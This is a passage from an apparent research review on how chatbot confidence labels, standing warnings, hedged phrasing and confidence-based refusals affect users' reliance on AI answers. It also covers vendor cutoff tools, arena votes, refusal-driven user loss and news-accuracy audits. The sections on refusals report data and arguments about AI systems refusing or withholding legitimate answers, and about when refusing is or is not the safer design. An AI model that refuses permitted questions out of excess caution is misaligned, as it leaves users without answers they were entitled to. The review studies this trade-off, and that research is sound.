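Participants had much less chance to check the AI's advice in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study of logic puzzles by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026). The 184 participants answered 20 multiple-choice puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. Each piece of advice came with a label showing whether the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

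The researchers call a confidence label calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if it was the reverse. Of the 20 puzzles, eight had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and five had moderate ones. Calibrated labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over people's first answers, while miscalibrated labels raised it by 2.

"Calibrated" has an unusual meaning here, because these labels separated right advice from wrong advice perfectly. The experiment was closer to a comparison of perfect labels with perfectly reversed ones. No real confidence score would match either, so the 20-point gain does not predict the effect of displaying a chatbot's confidence.

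Results for the high and low labels show whether the labels helped people judge the advice itself. The figures below are odds ratios. Values above 1 mean the harmful response was more common than the helpful one.

| Situation | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice, right first answer: switching compared with keeping the answer | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Right advice, wrong first answer: keeping the answer compared with correcting it | 0.53 | 5.96 |

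A low label protected people from wrong advice, but it also made them ignore right advice most of the time. On this measure, it reduced the use of right advice more than the use of wrong advice. The two rows involve different puzzles, and people whose first answer was right probably had better reasons to resist, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, there is no sign that the low label led people to look harder and find out which advice was good.

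Participants mostly did what the label suggested, even though the high and low labels correctly indicated whether the advice was right on only 8 of 15 puzzles. The benefit of such a label therefore depends almost entirely on the accuracy of the score behind it. If people ignore most advice labelled "low", showing it has nearly the same effect as withholding it. Participants also rated advice with a low label less useful than advice with a high one (1.87 versus 2.48 on a four-point scale).

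All participants saw the puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same advice and label. Some of the difference in results between calibrated and miscalibrated labels may therefore come from the puzzles, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Learning what a confidence score means

A biased score is less harmful if people learn to correct for the bias. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether they do. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants watched coloured dots for one second, saw an AI's judgment of which colour had the most dots, and decided whether the AI was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence score meant. After each round, they found out whether they were right.

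The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence scores differed. They were roughly accurate in one group, too high in another and too low in a third. In the fourth group they were reversed, so a high score meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Confidence score | Correct decisions, first ten rounds | Correct decisions, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
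| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated scores accepted 62% of wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, while accepting 92% of right ones. They had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious. The reversed score was the only one that many people still struggled to use. In that group, 44% were right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

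Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of the AI's score

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. The number b represents general trust in the AI, and w represents how strongly a person responds to the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, so b alone determines how people read it. At the start, b was about 0.6, so people took a score of 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 rounds with inflated scores, b had fallen to −1.9, and people took the same score to mean a 13% chance.

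Each round changes b by a learning rate times the gap between the outcome and what the person expected. The researchers estimated a rate of 0.46 for errors by the overconfident AI, so if someone believes an answer has an 80% chance of being right and it turns out wrong, b falls by 0.37. The rate for right answers was only 0.29, so trust fell faster than it recovered.

These results make calibration less essential for a score shown to users, because people can do some of the recalibration themselves if the score ranks answers well and they find out which answers were right. Both conditions were unusually favourable here. The distributions that generated the scores imply an AUROC of about 0.998, far above the published values for factual questions that Yona and colleagues collected. With a more typical AUROC of 0.80 and similar bell-shaped distributions, even someone who had learned the score's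 meaning perfectly would get only about 72% of these decisions right. Chatbot users also seldom get immediate feedback and may never learn that an answer was wrong.

#### Phrases in place of numbers

An earlier study found similar learning when confidence was expressed in words. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had people decide whether to use an AI's answers to questions about obscure capital cities or look up the answers later. People gained a point for using a right answer, lost a point for using a wrong one, and got nothing for choosing to look it up.

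In a preliminary test, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer. They chose to rely on the AI about 90% of the time when it sounded certain, nearly 90% when it used plain statements such as "The answer is...", and only about 10% when it sounded unsure. An answer without a flag therefore conveys confidence, even when the system's confidence is low. An operator who flags only some doubtful answers may be implying that the rest are reliable.

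Three further groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with feedback. In the first group, the phrases always matched whether the answer was right, and people made 97% of their decisions correctly. The second group saw five confidently worded errors in the first 20 rounds and accurate phrases after that. Its accuracy was 76% in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. The third group instead saw five right answers with doubtful wording, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 98%.

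A difference between the tasks may explain why overconfidence did lasting harm while people corrected inflated scores well. Li and Steyvers used a constant bias, so people could learn a rule for correcting it. Zhou and colleagues used occasional confident errors that later stopped. People could not have identified those errors from the wording and had no way of knowing that the system had improved, so some continued distrust was reasonable. The groups were also small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants.

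Hedges may also disappear in training, for the same reason that refusals can. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on human preferences. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases −1.86. In the model's preference data, doubtful phrases were slightly more common in the texts people rejected than in those they chose. An operator who wants flags may therefore have to add them outside the model, as they would a cutoff.

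### The same warning on every answer

Many chatbots display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. The notice doesn't identify which answers are wrong, so users can benefit from it only by using what they already know or can find out.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues found a small benefit of this kind in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024). They showed 419 Americans 18 answers to general questions, written by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. A third of the answers were accurate, a third contained subtle fabrications and a third contained obvious ones. For about half the participants, every answer carried a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

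| Kind of answer | Perceived accuracy without warning (1–5) | Perceived accuracy with warning (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrications | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrications | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered belief in the false answers and did not change belief in the accurate ones, but the effect was small. People recognised 32% of the subtly false answers as inaccurate with the warning and 25% without it. The warning did not change how often people chose to like or share false answers.

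The task may also have exaggerated the benefit, since participants had to judge the accuracy of every answer, and few people do that when they use a chatbot. A lower rating doesn't guarantee a better decision either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who worked with a language model whose output had plausible misinformation added. Those who relied on it too much often copied whole paragraphs and accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

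*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a trial that found no effect of a standing warning on medical students' decisions. The researchers gave 186 students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose a diagnosis, they received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without it.

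These students rarely followed the AI, so a warning could do little to make them more cautious. The estimate is also imprecise, since the odds of changing a diagnosis could have been anywhere from about half to 2.6 times as high with the warning (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Because Kıyak and colleagues made every case fit both diagnoses, the trial can't show whether the warning affected students' use of good and bad advice differently.

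### Wrong answers and the user's own doubt

Users could in principle make up for a system's lack of caution by saying "I don't know" when they are unsure. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether they do so when a wrong answer is available, in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the AI model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

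Participants could always decline to answer. In the first four experiments (1a to 3), those with access to AI could request its advice on each question, while in experiment 4 the advice appeared automatically. Some groups earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
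|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Blank and nonsensical replies counted as "I don't know". Across the conditions without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI advice was available. People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers as well as some "I don't know" replies. Only experiment 2 measured confidence, which rose on average from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without money at stake.

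Payments made people somewhat more careful. They requested less advice and gave more correct answers. In experiments 3 and 4, which reminded them of the payments before each question, those with AI also declined more often. But the AI still cost them money. In experiment 4, the published rates imply that the average participant lost about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and 39 cents with it.

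This is good evidence for withholding answers that are very likely to be wrong. Showing such an answer without qualification removes most of the user's caution, even when the user didn't request it and mistakes cost money. If the system shows nothing, many users will recognise that they don't know the answer. However, participants without AI never saw a refusal, so the comparison assumes that a refusal has no effect on people, which the experiment with clinicians called into question.

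The AI gave almost no correct answers, so the experiments can't measure the harm of withholding them. Any cutoff, even one that refused every question, would have looked excellent. As a rough calculation, suppose people in experiment 4 with money at stake would have answered correctly 90% of the time when the AI's advice was right, and wrongly otherwise. The experiment did not measure that 90% figure. Under that assumption, they would have earned more with the advice than without AI if at least about 40% of it was right. The true break-even point is probably somewhat higher, because people without AI would tend to do better on questions that the AI also gets right.

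Many current systems would pass that level even on these questions. Marcoccia and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and found that all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Nobody has shown with this design whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. It may be sensible if they do.

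The experiments also did not test a warning, so they compare withholding only with plain answers. The medical experiment suggests that a warning would have prevented some of the harm. On questions that the AI got wrong, the first-person hedge recovered about 60% of the accuracy that people lost by seeing plain answers. But participants in the medical experiment could search the internet for medical facts, and a search is much less likely to reveal the colour of a cartoon turtle.

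### Whether warnings fade

A common objection to flags is that people stop noticing them. Computer security warnings have the same problem, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a 2016 study by Anderson and colleagues of why the brain habituates to them. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that people also stop noticing AI disclaimers.

Todkar's own survey is weak evidence for this. Its 52 participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them, and the disclaimer's position on the page made no significant difference. But they reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can't have measured the effect of disclaimers very well. The survey also didn't test whether reactions changed with repetition.

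In the studies that did follow people over repeated decisions, the effects grew stronger over time. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants who saw accurately placed phrases relied on doubtful answers 7% of the time in the early rounds and about 1% after 20 rounds. People who saw numerical scores also responded to them more strongly by the end of 50 rounds. In both cases, the phrase or score varied from answer to answer and predicted errors well, and participants got immediate feedback, so they had good reason to keep paying attention.

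A standing disclaimer gives them no such reason, because it looks the same on right and wrong answers. In the 2024 experiment by Nahar and colleagues, a constant warning still had some effect on average over 18 answers, but the published averages don't show whether the effect shrank between the first and the last. All these studies took place in single sessions, most under half an hour, so they can't rule out habituation over weeks of daily use.

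Even a well-designed flag could lose its effect over time, because most of the answers worth flagging are right, as in the invented example from the theory of flagging. A user who checks ten answers that each have an 80% chance of being right will find that, on average, eight of the checks were unnecessary. After a few weeks, many users might reasonably stop checking, at least on questions where an error would do little harm.

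The same example shows how many users can stop noticing a flag before withholding the answer becomes better. When a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer with a 70% chance of being right was worth 0.15 with a flag, 0 if withheld and −0.50 without a warning. If a share f of users no longer notices the flag and treats the answer as plain, the average value is 0.15 × (1 − f) − 0.50 × f. This falls below 0 once f exceeds about 23%, so withholding the answer would then be better on average. At an 80% chance of being right, a plain answer and a refusal are worth the same, so users who stop noticing the flag lose its benefit but are no worse off on average than with a refusal.

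Refusals have an advantage here because a user can't absent-mindedly act on an answer that never appears. But users can learn to take the same question to another chatbot, so refusals may also lose some of their protective effect over time. To compare refusals with warnings or confidence levels, researchers would have to follow people for weeks with the feedback they normally get, and measure separately how often they act on right and wrong answers.

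## Withheld answers in products and public audits

Some companies already sell chatbot software that withholds answers below an adjustable confidence cutoff. The business that runs the chatbot sets the cutoff and writes the message users see instead.

### Cutoffs in commercial software

Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, for building applications on language models. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a Bedrock safeguard that compares each response with a reference text, such as a bank's list of charges. A grounding score measures whether the text supports the response, and a relevance score measures whether the response addresses the question. Suppose the text gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, and a user asks for Japan's. "The capital of Japan is London" would get a low grounding score, while "The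 capital of UK is London" would get a low relevance score.

The operator sets a cutoff between 0 and 0.99 for each score. If either score is below its cutoff, the user sees the operator's message instead of the response. The operator can also receive the result without blocking anything, so its own software could show the answer with a warning.

The grounding score measures how well an answer agrees with a document, not how likely the answer is to be right. A faithful summary of a mistaken document passes, and a correct answer that goes beyond the document may fail. The check needs a reference text, so it couldn't help a chatbot that answers the question about the television station from memory.

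AWS advises operators to set the cutoff according to how much inaccuracy they can tolerate, and says that finance, for example, may need a high one. For conversational uses of Standard, the newer version of the check, it suggests starting at 0.7. It does not give an error rate for that cutoff, so an operator who wants to keep errors below 5% would still have to grade a sample of answers. Running the check without blocking would be a good way to collect that sample, because the operator could see which answers each cutoff would have withheld.

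A software update can also change which answers a given cutoff withholds. The older version, Classic, lowers the score for reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing, so the two versions can score the same response differently. AWS tells operators to retest their cutoffs before switching. But if an operator edits any setting through the programming interface without specifying the version, the check goes back to Classic. A chatbot could then start refusing good answers even though its cutoff hasn't changed.

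Streaming also makes it hard to withhold answers, because users read a response while the model is still writing it. An irrelevant response can reach the user in full before the check flags it. To withhold answers reliably, the system has to finish and check each one before showing it, which makes every user wait.

The software also has a single message for blocked responses. If an operator used the same safeguard to filter forbidden topics, users would see the same text whether the software withheld an answer because the topic was forbidden or because confidence was low. They couldn't tell whether to rephrase the question, look elsewhere or drop the subject.

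Microsoft sells a simpler system that matches a user's question to answers in a stored collection. According to Microsoft's *Confidence score*, the default cutoff is 0, so the system returns every possible answer unless the operator changes the setting. The recommended cutoff for most projects is 50 out of 100. An operator who follows this recommendation will withhold answers scored from 30 to 50, which Microsoft describes as typically related to the question and partly answering it. Some users would probably prefer to see these answers with a warning.

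The standard replacement text, given in Microsoft's *Change default answer for custom question answering*, is "No good match found in KB". Few members of the public would know that KB stands for knowledge base. Operators can rewrite the text, and they should, because giving a reason substantially improved ratings of occasional refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

### Votes between two replies

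Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt. He labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. The classifier agreed with his labels on 88% of the replies he set aside for testing.

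The classifier separated ethical refusals from technical ones, which are based on a lack of information or ability, such as being unable to look up today's gold price. It also identified disclaimers, in which the model mentions a limitation but still attempts an answer. In one of Pasch's examples, the model says it can't predict Real Madrid's lineup for certain and then suggests a likely one.

| Reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
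|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

These raw figures depend partly on the other reply, since a refusal does better against another refusal. Pasch therefore adjusted for the models, the type of reply on the other side, and the length of each reply and its similarity to the prompt. After this adjustment, a technical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by 37. An answer with a technical disclaimer lowered it by 10, less than half as much as a technical refusal.

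The gap between the two kinds of refusal supports the idea that people resent having their request judged more than being told the AI lacks the information to answer. But the prompts also differed, which could explain some of the gap. Someone who wants a risqué joke may react to any refusal differently from someone who wants a gold price.

Wording made a small difference. Technical refusals won more often when their content was closer to the user's prompt, by 2.5 points for each standard deviation of similarity. Longer technical refusals did no better after controlling for similarity and other features. An operator who uses one fixed message for every withheld answer loses the benefit of matching the refusal to the prompt.

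The votes are good evidence of which reply people prefer when they see two side by side, but someone using a single chatbot has no second reply to compare. Side-by-side voting is unusually hard on refusals because the voter often already has an answer from the other model and loses nothing by voting against the one that declined.

Pasch also had no record of which answers were correct, so a refusal that lost to a false answer counts the same as one that lost to a true answer. Voters may not have known which answers were true. They had chosen to visit a site for comparing chatbots and, as Pasch notes, may not represent users in general. Many were probably trying out models rather than using the answers to make decisions.

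### Whether people leave

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used two large collections of real conversations to study whether refusals drive people away, which votes can't measure. The study relies on randomness in language model output, which can lead the same model to refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. If chance determines which user gets the refusal, comparing what the two users do next is close to an experiment.

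Kireyev measured whether users sent another message after the first reply. The study covered 15 models, four of them in two sets of conversations, and produced precise enough estimates for 13 of the 19 combinations of model and conversation set. In seven, a refusal made another message less likely, by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1 mini, the estimated drop was 0.2 points (95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.7 to a rise of 0.3), which rules out all but a tiny effect for the people and prompts in that set.

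All of these prompts had at least slight signs of risky content, so most of the refusals were probably due to policy rather than doubt. If people mind refusals due to doubt less, as the votes suggest, fewer of them should leave after one. The method also assumes that nothing else separates the refused conversations from the answered ones. A small difference in wording that affected both whether the model refused and whether the user continued could distort the result.

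Another message after a refusal is an ambiguous sign. One combination had a positive but very uncertain estimate, which Kireyev attributes to users who kept retrying the request. Someone who closes the chatbot after a refusal and asks a pharmacist counts as a loss by this measure, although that may be the best thing to do if the question is about drug doses.

It is also hard to judge long-term loyalty from one conversation. Kireyev cites a 2020 finding by Li and colleagues that about 45% of long-term abandonments of a chatbot came after a single failure to make progress. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the users who stayed had experienced the same failure.

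An operator with a confidence cutoff could run a cleaner test on its own records. It could compare what users do after seeing an answer that scored just above the cutoff with what they do after a refusal, when the withheld answer scored just below it. The answers in both groups should be about equally good, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the refusal, at least near the cutoff.

### News audits that count refusals and errors

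NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests the leading chatbots on false claims that are spreading online. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* classifies each response as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A debunk refutes the claim. A non-response neither refutes nor repeats it, for example by saying that the chatbot lacks the context to judge. A response that repeats the claim counts as misinformation, even if it urges caution.

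Between August 2024 and August 2025, non-responses fell from 31% to 0% and repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35%, according to the NewsGuard summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). The last two rows of the table follow from those figures.

| Result, average of ten chatbots | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
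| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims among answers given | 26% | 35% |

Most headlines reported that the error rate had doubled, but refutations also rose, by 14 points. NewsGuard has also published a "fail rate" that adds non-responses to false claims, for example in its report for June 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025). On that measure the chatbots improved, from 49% to 35%. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the fail rate counts a refusal as just as bad as a falsehood.

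The formulas given earlier provide a way to compare the 2024 and 2025 chatbots. If a refutation is worth 1, a non-response 0 and a repeated falsehood −L, the 2025 chatbots did more good only if L is below 14/17, or about 0.8. Most people would probably say that confirming a false news story does at least as much harm as refuting it does good, so by this measure the 2024 chatbots were better.

But a non-response is worth 0 only if the user then drops the question without harm. Suppose L is 2 and everyone who got no answer looked it up elsewhere with little effort. The earlier chatbots would still do better if those users had more than about a 45% chance of finding the truth. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) suggests that their chances may not be that good. Search engines failed to challenge false narratives more often than chatbots did, although NPR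 judged the two by different criteria. It counted a search as a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. Even so, a chatbot that is unsure about propaganda can serve users poorly by sending them to a search engine.

#### What caused the rise in errors

NewsGuard names the chatbots' growing readiness to answer as a key factor. If nothing else had changed, 17 of every 31 answers that replaced a refusal (55%) would have been false, compared with 26% of the answers chatbots were already giving. That would mean the chatbots had tended to refuse questions they were more likely to get wrong.

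Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that AI companies had also given their chatbots access to the web since the previous August. The Decoder reports that this led some of them to unreliable sources, including Russian propaganda sites with names like those of real newspapers. A chatbot that used to refute a false claim from memory might now find a page that supports it, so errors could rise even if the chatbot had never refused to answer.

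Web access could also explain part of the fall in refusals, because a chatbot that can search no longer has to decline questions about recent events. In that case, one change would have caused both trends, and bringing refusals back without fixing the search results might withhold many correct answers.

The companies also replaced their models during the year, and NewsGuard tests whichever false claims are circulating at the time. Some are harder to refute than others, especially during breaking news, when accurate reports are scarce. In a small set, a few hard claims could move the average for all ten chatbots.

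Results for individual chatbots are even less certain. The Decoder reports that Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims at the same rate in both years, 36.67%, which would match 11 false answers out of 30. With a sample of 30, the measured rate could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. The result does at least show that individual chatbots' rates did not all follow the average.

An auditor could separate the causes by testing the same model on the same claims with web search on and off, and by asking for a best guess after every refusal, as Zong and colleagues did.

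In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends using leading prompts and prompts that imitate people trying to spread propaganda, because real users write both. However, refusing to write a propaganda article is a policy decision and may have nothing to do with doubt. The 31% non-response rate in 2024 probably included both policy refusals and refusals due to doubt.

In January 2026, 11 chatbots tested on 10 false claims repeated them a little over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That is lower than in August 2025, but the test used different claims and slightly more chatbots. The rate alone doesn't show whether chatbots had become better at refuting claims or had started declining to answer again.

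#### Ordinary questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested a wider range of news questions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed replies from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. The most common were sourcing problems, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it, which affected 31% of replies. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its replies, and the other three assistants had them in fewer than 25%.

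On questions about the BBC's own news, the share of replies with significant problems fell from 51% in a study published in February 2025 to 37% in the later one, ASIS International reports. NewsGuard's error rate rose over much of the same period. Both can be true because a chatbot can get better at ordinary news questions while getting worse at recognising fresh propaganda. But if NewsGuard's error rate rose because chatbots were answering more questions, some sign of the same damage should appear elsewhere, and the BBC results improved.

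The EBU and BBC guide to these problems lists both refusing legitimate news questions and using an over-confident tone as failures. A chatbot therefore can't meet the guide's standards by declining whenever it is unsure, or by answering everything in the same tone.

A grounding check like Amazon's might catch some of the sourcing problems, because it compares a reply with a source text. It would not flag an accurate summary of a propaganda site, so an operator would also need a way to judge the sources.

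An older comparison of search tools seems to link answering every query with making more mistakes. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that in this comparison ChatGPT Search was the only tool to answer all 200 queries, and was completely wrong on 57% and completely right on 28%. Perplexity had the lowest failure rate, at 37%. The tools also differed in their models and search methods, so the comparison can't show how many errors ChatGPT Search would have avoided by declining more often. It would have avoided many if it could have spotted most of its wrong answers.

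### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separates the risk that a model makes a mistake, such as giving a wrong medication dose, from the risk that it follows a harmful instruction. To limit the damage from mistakes, it lists avoiding errors, expressing uncertainty, "staying within bounds" and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It mentions refusal as a response to harmful instructions.

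OpenAI wants a model that can't do a task to say so, do whatever else the user asked for, and refuse only if there is no way to proceed. Together, these passages imply an order of preference: a plain answer if the model is sure, a hedged or partial one if it isn't, and a refusal as the last resort.

Under the cost formulas, that order is a better fit for a user who can check the answer than for the user in the medication example, where a refusal may be safer. But OpenAI also promises users of its own products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and someone in an emergency may have nobody else to ask.

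According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the document on 18 August 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change is relevant to prompts like NewsGuard's, where the best reply is usually to correct the premise, because a refusal leaves the user believing it.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, puts more weight on judgment. An online summary by hugobowne quotes its statement that the risks of excessive caution are "just as real to us" as those of harm or dishonesty. The statement rules out treating a refusal as automatically safe, but it still allows more caution about drug doses than about television stations, because the size of each risk can vary from case to case.

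*The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary on the constitution, notes that its standards of honesty also include being calibrated. That favours hedging a doubtful answer over stating it flatly or hiding it. Another standard, in hugobowne's summary, is freedom from "epistemic cowardice", which usually means being vague to avoid taking a position. Making a doubtful date less specific isn't epistemic cowardice, provided the model has a real reason for doubt and doesn't hide it.

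These documents state aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet them. Product changes can also conflict with these aims. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing", and said the update reflected user feedback. It also reported that answers became more accurate. Such feedback, like satisfaction ratings, will tend to favour removing too many caveats, though removing needless ones does no harm.

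OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models broad freedom to set their own rules, and trusts that those that restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market". Competition probably also favours lower confidence cutoffs, even where they leave users worse informed.
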